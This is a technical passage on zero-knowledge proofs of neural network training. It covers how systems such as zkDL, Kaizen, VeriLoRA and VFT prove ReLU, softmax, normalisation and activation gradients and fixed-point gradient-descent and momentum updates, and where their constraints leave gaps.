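zkDL, a system by Sun and colleagues, handles the rescaling of Z, the ReLU and the ReLU's backward pass in one protocol. Both Z and the incoming gradient dA have scale S². With S = 2¹⁶ and 32-bit rescaled values, Z and dA each have 48 bits before rescaling. For each neuron and example, the protocol works as follows.

1. The prover writes Z as 48 bits in two's complement, the usual binary format for signed integers, in which the top bit counts as −2⁴⁷ and the others as 1, 2, 4 and so on. The top bit b is 1 if Z is negative and 0 otherwise.
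2. The upper 32 bits, read as a signed integer, give Z/S rounded down. Adding the highest of the 16 dropped bits turns this into rounding to the nearest integer, with ties going up. The result is the rescaled value Z′, and the lower 16 bits determine the remainder.
3. The activation is A = (1 − b)Z′.
4. The prover writes the incoming gradient dA as another 48 bits and rescales it in the same way to dA′, with its own remainder.
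5. The gradient with respect to Z is dZ = (1 − b)dA′, with the same b as in step 3.
6. Every one of the 96 bits x satisfies x(x − 1) = 0.

The sixth step makes separate range checks unnecessary, since 16 binary digits can't represent a remainder outside its range. It also leaves the prover no choice about b, because each 48-bit integer has exactly one such representation and zkDL's field, at about 255 bits, is too large for 48-bit values to wrap around. If a value needed more than 48 bits, an honest prover would have no valid witness and could not complete the proof. Sun and colleagues saw no overflow in their experiments.

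The prover commits only to the bits, because Z, A, dA and dZ all follow from them. The test network evaluates ReLU 524,288 times per step, so the commitment covers about 50 million bits, nearly five times the number of weights.

To check all these equations at once, the verifier multiplies each by a random weight and adds them up. The verifier or a hash function must draw the random point for the check that all bits are binary, because a prover who chose it could pick one where the errors of several non-binary values cancel. The appendix describing this method mistakenly has the prover draw the point. With that corrected, the ReLU proof for one training step of the test network takes 87 field elements plus a small constant, and one opening of the commitment to the bits.

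### One neuron in both directions

If S = 16 and the rescaled values and remainders have four bits each, the whole protocol fits in eight bits per number. Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.5 and 0.75 and weights 0.375 and 0.3125. Multiplied by S, these become the integers 8, 12, 6 and 5.

In the forward pass, Z = 8 × 6 + 12 × 5 = 108, which stands for 108/256, or about 0.42. In binary, 108 is 0110 1100.

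- The top bit is 0, so b = 0.
- The upper half, 0110, is 6. The highest dropped bit is 1, so Z′ = 7.
- The remainder is 108 − 7 × 16 = −4.
- The activation is A = 1 × 7 = 7, or 0.4375.

In the backward pass, suppose the layer above has a single neuron with gradient −10, connected to this one by a weight of 5. Then dA = −50, which is 1100 1110 in two's complement.

- The upper half, 1100, is −4. The highest dropped bit is 1, so dA′ = −3.
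- The remainder is −50 + 3 × 16 = −2.
- Since b = 0, dZ = 1 × (−3) = −3, or −0.1875. The exact value is about −0.195.

With dZ = −3, the first backward product gives the weight gradients, −3 × 8 = −24 and −3 × 12 = −36. The second gives the gradients for the layer below, −3 × 6 = −18 and −3 × 5 = −15. All four are at scale S², and the layer below's own ReLU protocol rescales the last two.

If Z had been −108, or 1001 0100 in binary, the top bit would have been 1, so A and dZ would both have been 0. A prover who wanted the gradient to pass would have to change the top bit, but then the eight bits would no longer add up to −108.

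### The derivative at zero

ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive inputs. At zero, any slope from 0 to 1 is defensible. PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the most widely used training libraries, all choose 0, so the gradient passes only where the input Z is positive. *BitSparse* defines the gradient the same way.

In zkDL the gradient passes where Z ≥ 0, including at Z = 0, because the top bit of zero is 0. The formal soundness statement in the paper's appendix confirms this, but the main text first defines the mask by the sign of the rounded value Z′. The two definitions differ for small negative numbers that round to zero, such as Z = −3 at S = 16. The constraints block the gradient there because they use the top bit of the unrounded Z, while the main text's definition would let it pass. The activation is 0 either way, so a test of the forward pass would not reveal the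 difference.

A fixed-point program that copied the libraries would need to specify whether it tests Z before or after rounding. The table compares the four rules at S = 16.

| Z | Z′ | zkDL's constraints (Z ≥ 0) | zkDL's main text (Z′ ≥ 0) | Library rule before rounding (Z > 0) | Library rule after rounding (Z′ > 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −1 | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
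| −3 | 0 | blocked | passes | blocked | blocked |
| 0 | 0 | passes | passes | blocked | blocked |
| 3 | 0 | passes | passes | passes | blocked |
| 20 | 1 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

How often this matters depends on whether the rule uses the unrounded Z or the rounded Z′. If the pre-activations in the test network followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, about three of the 524,288 values in each step would round to zero at S = 2¹⁶, and about 800 would at S = 2⁸. An unrounded Z of exactly zero would occur by chance only about once in 20,000 steps at S = 2¹⁶. Exact zeros can also occur systematically, because a layer without bias terms outputs exactly zero whenever all its inputs are zero, as happens when a convolution passes over a black patch of an image.

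The value chosen for ReLU's derivative at zero can affect ordinary training. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) compared different values on several networks and image datasets. In 32-bit floating point, the choice changed the gradients considerably about half of the time, although in theory it should hardly matter. For plain gradient descent, 0 seemed to be the best value, while batch normalisation and Adam dampened the effect. These experiments used floating point, where zeros arise differently, so they don't show how much accuracy zkDL's rule would gain or lose.

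The rule is part of the declared training program, like the rounding rule, whatever its effect on accuracy. zkDL's rule could be changed in either of two ways without an extra constraint. If the prover decomposes Z − 1 into bits instead of Z, the top bit is 0 exactly when Z > 0, and the only side effect is that exact ties round down instead of up. If the prover decomposes Z − S/2, the rule becomes Z′ > 0. The upper bits then equal Z′ − 1, so the activation formula adds 1 back.

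The overview at the start of Sun and colleagues' paper describes the protocol with an encoding that would let the prover choose whether the gradient passes at every exact zero. It represents Z by an absolute value and a sign s, linked by the equation Z = |Z|(2s − 1), where s is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. If Z = 0, both values of s satisfy the equation, and the prover could pick either one as the gradient mask, since s serves as both sign and mask. The full protocol avoids this problem because it uses two's complement, which has only one zero.

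### Max pooling

Max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window, has the same difficulty with ties. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues prove c = max(a, b) with the equation (c − a)(c − b) = 0 and range checks that c − a and c − b are nonnegative. They use this inside softmax, but it also works for the forward pass of max pooling, where windows with more than two values need several of these comparisons.

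The backward pass sends the whole gradient to the larger input, so the prover needs a bit s with da = s·dc and db = (1 − s)·dc. If a = b, the forward constraints hold whichever input s selects. Ties are common when pooling follows ReLU, because many windows contain several zeros. A range check showing that

s(a − b) + (1 − s)(b − a − 1)

is not negative removes the choice. With s = 1 it requires a ≥ b, and with s = 0 it requires b > a, so the first input wins every tie.

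### Combining the proofs of many layers and steps

A standard sumcheck proof of a neural network works from the output back to the input. The protocol of Liang and colleagues, which covers only the forward pass, starts with a claim about the last layer's output at a random point. Sumcheck reduces this to a claim about that layer's weights and a claim about its input, and the claim about the input becomes the starting claim for the layer below. The verifier must check that each claim matches the next. In a proof of training, this chain of claims would also run through the backward pass and from each training step to the one before it.

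zkDL breaks this chain at every ReLU. Since the commitment to the bits fixes the values on both sides, the prover can justify a claim about any layer by opening the commitment, without waiting for the proof of another layer. The products of different layers and steps become independent statements, and the prover can combine all those of the same kind into one proof, in any order.

Combining two products takes one additional sumcheck round. Suppose the prover claims that 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 5 = 20.

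1. The verifier picks a random number, say 3, which gives the two products the weights −2 and 3. The combined claim is −2·6 + 3·20 = 48.
2. The prover sends g(x) = (5x − 2)(2 + 2x)(3 + 2x). The first factor runs through the two weights, the second through the left-hand numbers 2 and 4, and the third through the right-hand numbers 3 and 5.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = −12 + 60 = 48, picks another random number, say 2, and computes g(2) = 336.
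4. Dividing by the first factor, which is 8, leaves 42. This is a claim about the single product 6 × 7.

When the numbers are replaced by matrices, the last step leaves one matrix product, which the protocol above can verify. Combining N products takes log₂ N extra rounds. The test network has seven products between hidden layers in each forward pass, so a block of 16 steps has 112 products. These are padded to 128, so combining them takes seven extra rounds, followed by a single matrix-product proof.

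The commitments also shrink, because their size in zkDL's scheme grows only with the square root of the amount of data. At a batch size of 64, Sun and colleagues report 270 kilobytes of commitments per step when they combine proofs only within each step, and 8.7 kilobytes per step when they combine them across 1,024 steps.

Combining works well only for operations of the same type and similar size. A convolution and a matrix product use different protocols, and padding a small layer to the size of a large one wastes computation. The forward stack contains every layer's weights, but the backward stack omits the first layer's because that layer has no input gradient. A further sumcheck proves that both stacks refer to the same committed weights. The prover also has to store the intermediate values of every step in a block until it has proved the block, so a long training run needs many separate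 proofs.

When layers are proved separately, soundness depends on having a constraint for every link between them. Sharma's master's thesis, *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (2026), found that such a constraint was missing in a much simpler setting, linear regression. The gradient there is Xᵀe, where X holds the data and e holds the differences between predictions and labels. The verifier checked the product but not whether e matched the labels. If two examples have a single feature, with values 1 and 2, the gradient is e₁ + 2e₂, so a prover who can choose e freely can produce any gradient. Sharma fixed this with an additional sumcheck. In a deep network, the same kind of error could occur at any layer where one proof's output becomes another's input.

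### Kaizen and recursive proofs

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, keeps the layered structure within each iteration of gradient descent and combines the iterations by recursion. A verifier's checks are computations, so a prover can write them as constraints and prove that it ran them. The proof for iteration t shows that the new weights follow from the old ones and that a valid proof exists for iterations 1 to t − 1, so the latest proof covers the whole run. However, the constraints for the verifier can take more work than those for the training step, particularly the ones for opening commitments. Kaizen reduces this work by using commitments whose openings the prover can merge.

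The main practical difference is that Kaizen's verifier receives a 1.36-megabyte proof however many iterations the run has, while zkDL's verifier has to check a new proof for every block of steps. But recursion makes each proof depend on the one before it, so Kaizen can't shuffle and merge operations from different steps as zkDL does.

### Later systems

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) extends the recursive approach to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and apply the same weights at every position. The gradient of a shared weight matrix is the sum of the gradients from all positions. This sum is still a single matrix product if the activations from all positions are stacked into one tall matrix and the gradients into another. The hidden state at each position receives gradients from its own output and from the next position, and the proof has to show that these are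 added correctly. SUMMER proves the matrix operations with sumcheck and functions such as tanh with lookups. For a network with 12 million parameters, the final proof is 165 kilobytes, regardless of the number of iterations.

*Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, Sun's project page at the University of Waterloo, describes zkDL's ReLU protocol as superseded by tlookup, the lookup method of a later system for language-model inference. The page also announces that Sun has stopped working on the project, mainly because the remaining tasks, such as adapting models to fixed-point arithmetic, were too much for a few people. In a lookup table with columns for the input, the output and the gradient mask, the row for zero is either (0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1), so the table shows which derivative the proof uses at zero.

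Liao and colleagues' *VeriLoRA* proves fine-tuning that freezes the large weight matrices and trains small ones added beside them. The prover can skip the weight gradients of the frozen matrices, which removes one of the three matrix products for most of the model. It must still prove the input gradients, because the gradient passes through the frozen matrices to reach the trainable ones in earlier layers.

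Ray and El Jazmi (2025) avoid hand-written constraints by writing backpropagation as an ordinary fixed-point program in Rust and running it in a virtual machine that produces a proof of the execution. The code sets ReLU's derivative at zero, for example with a condition such as "if z > 0". But such virtual machines usually prove a program instruction by instruction, so they lose the advantage of checking a whole matrix product at once.

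## How are the gradients of losses, softmax and smooth activations proved?

In a network with square loss, the gradient that starts the backward pass is a single subtraction. Most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy, whose gradient contains a softmax. Transformers also use softmax, normalisation and smooth activations inside their layers. Proving these functions requires lookups and divisions, but their derivatives mostly reuse values from the forward pass.

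### Square loss

Square loss is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs z and the targets y, so its gradient is z − y. Because this is linear, the verifier can compute the gradient dZ at a random point by subtracting Y's value there from Z's, and the prover needs no new constraint. zkDL uses this loss, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues write that Kaizen also trains classifiers with it.

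With square loss, each output of a classifier has a fixed target, usually 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the outputs are 3 and 0 and the first class is correct, the gradient is (2, 0), so the update lowers the correct output even though the prediction is already right. The cross-entropy gradient is about (−0.05, 0.05), so the update raises that output slightly. One extreme output can also dominate a batch under square loss because the gradient is unbounded, whereas every entry of the cross-entropy gradient lies between −1 and 1.

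A classifier trained this way may still be accurate, because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. But its outputs aren't probabilities, which a language model needs in order to choose its next word. A proof of training with square loss also can't certify a run that used cross-entropy.

### The gradient of cross-entropy

Softmax turns the outputs z₁, …, zₖ, known as logits, into probabilities:

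pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Cross-entropy is −ln pₜ, where t is the correct class. Substituting the formula for pₜ gives

L = −zₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the first term with respect to zᵢ is −1 if i = t and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the second term is exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. The gradient is therefore pᵢ − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

The update uses the softmax but not the logarithm or the value of the loss, so a proof of training can omit both unless the loss is part of the claim, as it is in the forward-only certificates of Liang and colleagues.

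The proof must also tie y to the committed data. If the dataset stores each token's number in the vocabulary, the prover can show that every yⱼ is 0 or 1, that they add up to 1, and that Σⱼ j·yⱼ equals the stored number. Without these constraints, the prover could train towards other labels. Sharma found a similar missing link in linear regression. In fine-tuning on questions and answers, the loss usually covers only the answer. Liang and colleagues express this with a mask that is 0 for the question's tokens and 1 for the answer's. In a proof of training, the same mask would multiply each token's gradient.

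### Softmax in fixed point

ZkAudit, the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, computes softmax in four steps:

1. Find the largest logit through a chain of pairwise comparisons, with the constraints for c = max(a, b) given earlier, and subtract it from every logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it divides every exponential by the same number.
2. Look up the exponential of each difference. The largest is exp(0) = 1, which is S in fixed point, and the others lie between 0 and S.
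3. Add the exponentials. For k classes, the sum lies between S and kS, so it can't be zero.
4. Multiply each exponential by S a second time, and divide it by the sum with rounded division.

The paper illustrates the second multiplication with two logits, ln ½ and 0, at a scale factor of 1,000. The scaled exponentials are 500 and 1,000, which sum to 1,500. The exact probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3.

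| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide directly | 500/1,500 and 1,000/1,500 | 0 and 1 |
| Rescale the sum first | 1,500 becomes 2, then 500/2 and 1,000/2 | 250 and 500 |
| Multiply by S again | 500,000/1,500 and 1,000,000/1,500 | 333 and 667 |

Direct division cancels the scale factor, so the results represent 0 and 0.001. Rescaling the sum first rounds 1.5 up to 2, which makes both probabilities 25% too small (the paper reports 33%). The third method is correct to the nearest unit. The witness for its first result satisfies 2 × 500,000 + 1,500 = 3,000 × 333 + 2,500, and the remainder is below 3,000 as required.

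In exact arithmetic, subtracting any number other than the maximum would give the same probabilities, but in fixed point, rounding can change them. If the prover could subtract 7 in the example above, the exponentials would be 0.46 and 0.91 units, which round to 0 and 1, and the probabilities would be 0 and 1,000. The proof therefore has to show that the subtracted number is one of the logits and that no logit exceeds it.

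Subtracting the maximum also limits the size of the exponential table. At S = 1,000, any difference below −7.6 has an exponential of less than half a unit, so about 7,600 rows are enough. At S = 2¹⁶, the limit is −11.8, which takes about 772,000 rows. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues removed their softmax optimisations, training failed because intermediate values left the range the proof could handle.

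VeriLoRA avoids both the division and the large table. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials is the same as subtracting its logarithm from every logit, so Liao and colleagues have the prover compute this logarithm as a shift. The probability is then a single exponential, which the prover splits by digits. For example,

exp(−2.37) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.3) × exp(−0.07),

so three tables of ten rows can replace one table of 1,000. VeriLoRA uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536 rows.

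The shift needs a separate check, which the paper doesn't list. A wrong shift still satisfies the paper's three conditions, which are that the digits add up to the input, each exponential comes from its table, and the product is right. For the logits ln ½ and 0, the correct shift is about 0.41, but a shift of 1.41 would give probabilities of 0.12 and 0.25. With a very large shift, every probability would be zero, and the gradient for the correct class would be −1 however good the prediction was. Checking that each row of probabilities adds up to 1, within an allowance for rounding, would catch these errors. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* includes such a check in its system, VFT.

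### Small gradients and loss scaling

Exact softmax gradients add up to zero because the probabilities and the labels both add up to 1, but rounding can change the sum. With three equal logits and S = 1,000, each probability rounds to 333, so the gradients are −667, 333 and 333, which add up to −1. Each entry is a third of a unit too low. This error shifts all three logits equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. The layer below still receives a slightly wrong gradient, because the backward product multiplies the entries by different weights.

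A program could restore the zero sum by defining the gradient of the correct class as minus the sum of the others, here −666. This needs no range check, but it doesn't help when the scale factor is too small for the number of classes. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and S = 2¹⁶, an even share of the probability is 0.44 units, which rounds to zero. Many unlikely tokens can then together hold a substantial probability but contribute nothing to the gradient.

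Gradients also round to zero when the model is confident in the correct class. For logits 8 and 0, with the first class correct, the exact gradient is about (−0.00034, 0.00034). At S = 1,000, each entry is about a third of a unit in size, so both round to zero and the example has no effect on any weight. The error from one such example is small, but the exact gradients of 10,000 of them could add up to more than 3.

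Loss scaling, a remedy from 16-bit floating-point training, multiplies the loss by a constant K. This makes every gradient in the backward pass K times as large, and the optimizer divides them by K at the end. In fixed point, this means storing gradients at scale KS instead of S.

The factor has to be applied before rounding, since a gradient already rounded to zero stays zero when multiplied by 64. With K = 64 in the example above, the exponential table and the division both use a scale of 64,000. The smaller exponential is then 21 units and the gradient is (−21, 21), or about 0.00033 in magnitude for each entry. The table grows from about 7,600 rows to 11,800.

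Loss scaling reduces the largest gradient that a fixed number of bits can represent. A signed 32-bit number at S = 2¹⁶ covers values from −32,768 to 32,768, but with K = 256 it covers gradients only from −128 to 128. Floating-point software often raises K until a value overflows, then skips that training step and lowers K. A proof could include such a rule in the declared program, but a constant K is simpler.

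A tolerance can erase small gradients just as rounding does. By default, VFT allows the absolute errors in a row of softmax probabilities to sum to at most 0.003. The absolute values of the entries in the gradient p − y sum to 2(1 − pₜ), where pₜ is the probability the model gives the correct token. This sum is less than 0.003 whenever pₜ is above 99.85%. If the prover may choose any value within the tolerance, it can drop these examples from training, and it can reverse their gradients when pₜ is above 99.925%.

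The ablations in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* show what a tighter tolerance requires. The last column compares perplexity, a measure of prediction error, with that of a run without proofs.

| Softmax tolerance | Proving time per step | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0015 | 18.7 s | 2.0% |
| 0.003 | 16.8 s | 2.2% |
| 0.006 | 15.0 s | 2.9% |

These runs used an honest prover, so they measure the effect of the approximation, not what a dishonest prover could do with the tolerance.

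### Softmax inside attention

A transformer's attention layer lets each token use information from other tokens. The layer computes the query, key and value matrices Q, K and V from its input. It then computes the scores Z = QKᵀ/√d, where d is a public constant, applies softmax to each row of Z to get the weights P, and outputs O = PV.

Given dO, the rules for matrix products from the previous section yield

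- dV = Pᵀ dO and dP = dO Vᵀ,
- dQ = dZ K/√d and dK = dZᵀ Q/√d.

What remains is to get dZ from dP. Increasing zⱼ by a small amount h raises pⱼ by h·pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and lowers every other pᵢ by h·pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on the loss gives, for each row,

dzⱼ = pⱼ(dpⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢ dpᵢ).

This formula contains no exponential or division. The prover has already committed to P for the forward pass, so the backward pass needs only products, one sum per row and the usual rescaling. For example, with p = (333, 667) and dp = (600, 0) at S = 1,000, the sum rescales to 200. Subtracting it from each entry of dp gives (400, −200). Multiplying these entries by those of p and rescaling gives (133, −133), while the exact values are 133.3 and −133.3.

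The same formula gives p − y for cross-entropy, but it uses the intermediate gradient dpₜ = −1/pₜ. If the model predicts an example so badly that pₜ rounds to zero, a program that handled the logarithm and the softmax separately would have to divide by zero. Computing p − y directly avoids this division.

Language models also stop tokens from attending to later ones by setting those attention weights to zero. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) notes that the derivative is zero at these positions too. In the formula above, this follows from the factor pⱼ, so once the forward proof constrains these weights to zero, the backward pass needs no separate constraint.

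Long inputs make the attention weights small. VFT stores numbers with 14 binary digits after the point by default and trains on sequences of 2,048 tokens. If a token attends to all of them equally, each weight is 1/2,048, which is 8 times the smallest positive number this format can store. Rounding can change a weight of that size by about 6%.

### Normalisation

Normalisation keeps the values in a layer at a similar size. RMSNorm divides a row x of n values by its root mean square ρ = √(Σᵢ xᵢ²/n + ε), where ε is a small constant, and multiplies each value by a trained weight γᵢ. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) proves RMSNorm for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. The prover supplies ρ as an integer square root, and the constraints enforce ρ² ≤ Σᵢ xᵢ²/n + ε < (ρ + 1)².

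To find the gradient, let x̂ᵢ = xᵢ/ρ be the normalised values and gᵢ = γᵢ dyᵢ the gradient that arrives at them. Changing xⱼ affects the output directly and also changes ρ, which affects every value in the row. Together the two effects give

dxⱼ = (gⱼ − x̂ⱼ · M)/ρ, where M is the mean of gᵢx̂ᵢ over the row.

Layer normalisation also subtracts the row's mean in the forward pass. Its gradient has gⱼ − mean(g) in place of gⱼ, and ρ becomes the standard deviation. Neither formula needs a new square root. The prover can divide by the committed ρ with one rounded division per entry, or multiply by 1/ρ if the forward pass has already produced it.

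For example, suppose x = (1, 7), γ = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), ignoring ε. The mean square is 25, so ρ = 5 and x̂ = (0.2, 1.4). Then M = 0.1 and the gradient is (0.196, −0.028). Its dot product with x is 1 × 0.196 − 7 × 0.028 = 0, so moving x a small distance along its own direction doesn't change the loss to first order. This is expected, because doubling x also doubles ρ and leaves the output the same.

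Rounding matters most for rows with small values. If ρ is only 10 units, rounding it down can lose up to 9% of its value, and the error enters both the output and the gradient. If the whole row is zero, the division is undefined without ε, so a declared program has to specify ε. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) rules out such rows for this reason in a proof about RMSNorm's output.

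### Smooth activations

Many transformers replace ReLU with a smooth function. SiLU is xσ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Their derivatives are

- SiLU′(x) = σ(x)(1 + x(1 − σ(x))),
- GELU′(x) = Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the normal density.

A prover can use one table with columns for the input, output and derivative for both the forward and backward passes, instead of evaluating these formulas. Liao and colleagues use separate tables for the activation and its derivative, so both lookups must refer to the same committed input.

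The program has to declare the derivative separately because it can't be computed from the fixed-point activation. Rounding turns the activation into a step function, whose slope is zero except at the jumps. The derivative column therefore holds rounded values of the smooth activation's exact derivative.

The error depends on the spacing h between the table's rows. Using the nearest row shifts the input by at most h/2, so the derivative is off by at most h/2 times the largest second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU and about 0.8 for GELU. With linear interpolation between neighbouring rows, the largest error shrinks with h² instead of h. The bounds below, in units, are for S = 2¹⁶ and a range from −16 to 16. They exclude the rounding of the stored entries, which adds at most half a unit.

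| Quantity | Nearest of 65,536 rows | Straight lines between 4,097 rows |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 17.6 | 0.25 |
| SiLU derivative | 8.0 | 0.15 |
| GELU | 18.1 | 0.40 |
| GELU derivative | 12.8 | 0.39 |

Interpolation gives a much smaller error with a sixteenth of the rows, but requires an extra multiplication and rescaling per value. VFT uses interpolated tables for GELU, and its public description of the training run includes an error limit for them.

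The table's range also matters because SiLU approaches zero slowly. A table that stopped at −8 and returned zero below it would be wrong by up to 176 units for SiLU, but by far less than one unit for GELU.

The largest derivative error in the table, 12.8 units or 0.0002, changes the gradient by only 0.02% of the incoming gradient. A rounding error can have a much larger effect with ReLU, because moving an input across zero switches the whole gradient on or off.

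In LLaMA and several other model families, a gated SiLU layer computes two vectors g and u from the same input and outputs h = SiLU(g) × u, entry by entry. The gradients are dg = dh × u × SiLU′(g) and du = dh × SiLU(g). Sumcheck can prove these products directly. Liao and colleagues instead describe a lookup table of all possible products, but a table with 65,536 rows can only cover pairs of 8-bit numbers.

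### Which systems prove a transformer's backward pass?

In their November 2026 review, Xia and colleagues list two systems that prove update steps for language models, VeriLoRA and VFT. Both train only LoRA adapters, the small matrices added beside the frozen weights.

VeriLoRA covers the forward pass, the backward pass and a plain gradient-descent update. Liao and colleagues tested it on six LLaMA and OPT models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. A step with one training example took between 122 and 249 seconds to prove, excluding commitment time. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing outsourced fine-tuning, labels these figures self-reported. Xia and colleagues have since rerun the code and completed a step for a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens in 327 seconds, though their paper shares an author with VeriLoRA.

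These runs show that the software works at this scale. They don't show that its constraints describe the correct gradient, and the formulas in the paper differ from it in three places:

- **The direct path.** A transformer layer adds the attention output to its final output directly, and also sends it through a feed-forward block. The gradient should contain a term for each path, but the printed formula has only the one for the feed-forward block.
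- **Normalisation.** The formula multiplies by γ but leaves out the division by ρ and the correction for the change in ρ. In the RMSNorm example above, this would give (1, 0) instead of (0.196, −0.028).
- **The layers below.** VeriLoRA's adapters change only the value matrices, whose gradient needs P but not the softmax derivative. To reach the layer below, however, the gradient also has to pass through the queries and keys, which does require that derivative. The paper doesn't write it out, and it takes the gradient at each layer's output as given.

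The code may well compute the right gradient, since training libraries derive it automatically. But a verifier relies on the constraints, so a proof based on the printed formulas would certify a different update.

VFT has a broader scope, with adapters in the attention and feed-forward layers that are updated with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Its paper gives the loss and the softmax approximation but no constraints for the derivatives, and Xia and colleagues note that it doesn't report the size of its model. The paper states that the backward pass uses "fixed frozen Jacobians", where a Jacobian is the table of derivatives that a layer applies to a gradient. A linear layer with frozen weights has a fixed Jacobian, but the derivatives of softmax, normalisation and GELU depend on the current activations and so change with every batch. If the phrase is meant literally, the proof checks an approximation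 to the gradient.

The other recent transformer systems discussed here, including Wang's version of DeepSeek, the separate inference system NanoZK by Wang, and the loss certificates of Liang and colleagues, prove only the forward pass. Their constraints for softmax, normalisation and activations already produce most of the values the derivatives need. Proving the complete backward pass would also require the products and sums described above, the derivative tables, and constraints linking them to the forward pass.

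The gradient formulas themselves could also be wrong, and computer-checked proofs can reduce that risk. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* contains such proofs that its backward passes for layer normalisation and self-attention are exact derivatives. A proof system could start from these formulas, but its designers would still have to show that the field constraints match them, up to the declared rounding.

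## How are gradient descent and momentum updates carried out in fixed point?

The update multiplies a gradient by a small learning rate. The result is often less than half the smallest step the fixed-point format can represent, so rounding leaves the weight unchanged. Rounding can also stop momentum's running average from decaying to zero. A program can avoid both problems by storing weights with more fractional bits, carrying rounding remainders from step to step, or rounding at random, but each remedy adds to the proof.

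### The update with every scale factor

For one weight, let G be the sum of A(i, k)dZ(i, j) over the batch. Both factors have scale S, so G has scale S². The program stores the learning rate as η̂, the integer nearest to ηS. For a batch of B examples, the update is

W ← W − round(η̂G / (BS²)).

The product η̂G has scale S³, so dividing by S² returns it to the scale of the weights, and dividing by B turns the sum into an average. The table shows one update with S = 2¹⁶, B = 64, a learning rate of 0.001 and an average gradient of 0.005.

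| Quantity | Real value | Scale | Integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient summed over the batch, G | 0.32 | S² | 1,374,389,535 |
| Learning rate, η̂ | 0.001 | S | 66 |
| Product, η̂G | 0.00032 | S³ | 90,709,709,310 |
| Step, after dividing by 64S² = 2³⁸ | 0.000005 | S | 0.33, which rounds to 0 |

This version rounds once. A program could also round the average gradient to scale S before multiplying by η̂, but this would require a second range check and would change the step by at most 0.0005 units before the final rounding.

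Where the program divides by B matters more. Training libraries usually divide in the loss gradient, before the backward pass. In fixed point, this would remove six bits of precision from every gradient in the network, so it is better to divide at the end.

### When a step vanishes

If g is the average gradient, the step is ηgS units. Rounding to the nearest integer turns it into zero whenever

|g| < 1/(2ηS).

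In the example, the limit is about 0.0076, so a gradient of 0.005 never changes the weight, however often it recurs. In exact arithmetic, the same gradient would move the weight by 0.05 over 10,000 steps. *Stochastic Rounding Increases Small Singular Values* (2026) describes this effect in numerical computing generally, where it is called stagnation.

The limit depends on the learning rate as much as on the scale factor:

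| Scale factor | η = 0.01 | η = 0.001 | η = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹² | 0.012 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 2¹⁶ | 0.00076 | 0.0076 | 0.076 |
| 2²⁴ | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |

Rounding down doesn't solve the problem. A step of +0.33 units becomes 0 and leaves the weight unchanged, but a step of −0.33 becomes −1 and raises the weight by a full unit. If the gradient alternates between 0.005 and −0.005, the weight should stay where it is, but it rises by one unit every two steps. After 10,000 steps, it has risen by 5,000 units, or 0.076. If the program rounds down W − ηg rather than the step, the weight falls.

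Proving takes longer when the whole computation uses a larger scale factor. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues measured 47.5 seconds to prove a training step on one image at S = 2¹² and 328.3 seconds at S = 2¹⁵.

### The missing rounding step in zkDL

zkDL has remainders for Z and for the incoming gradient dA, but none for the weight gradient. Sun and colleagues define that gradient as a matrix product, which leaves it at scale S², and they leave the update to whichever optimizer the trainer selects. Their completeness and soundness theorems assume that ReLU and its backward pass, with the rescaling built into them, are the only non-arithmetic operations. An update that rounds is another such operation, so the theorems don't cover it.

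Adding it would be a substantial extension. In the example above, the division by 2³⁸ leaves a 38-bit remainder for each weight. For the test network's 10.5 million weights, a proof by bit decomposition would need about 400 million additional bits per step, eight times as many as zkDL's ReLU protocol needs. Lookups would need fewer committed values, but still several for every weight.

The assumption can also hold literally if the weights have a fine enough scale. Suppose η = 2⁻¹⁰ and B = 64, and the program stores weights at scale 2⁴⁸ while activations and gradients stay at 2¹⁶. One unit of G, at scale 2³², should then move the weight by 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁻⁶ × 2⁻³² = 2⁻⁴⁸, which is exactly one unit of the weight. The update becomes

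W ← W − G,

with no rounding. Because zkDL's commitments are additive, the verifier could check this subtraction on the commitments themselves.

The rounding moves to the ReLU protocol, which must now drop 48 bits from Z and dA instead of 16. This adds 32 bits for each of about a million values, or 34 million bits in total. Rounding the updates at the same learning rate would take about 336 million bits. The number of ReLU values grows with the batch size while the number of weights stays fixed, so for this network the two methods need the same number of bits at a batch size of about 640. The longer weights also take more work to commit to.

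Sun and colleagues don't describe such a scheme. It works only for plain gradient descent, because momentum and weight decay multiply a stored value by a fraction at every step, and without rounding the number of digits would keep growing.

### Momentum and its dead zone

With momentum, the program stores the running average m at scale S and the decay β as the integer β̂. The update takes two divisions:

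m ← round((Bβ̂m + G) / (BS)), then W ← W − round(η̂m/S).

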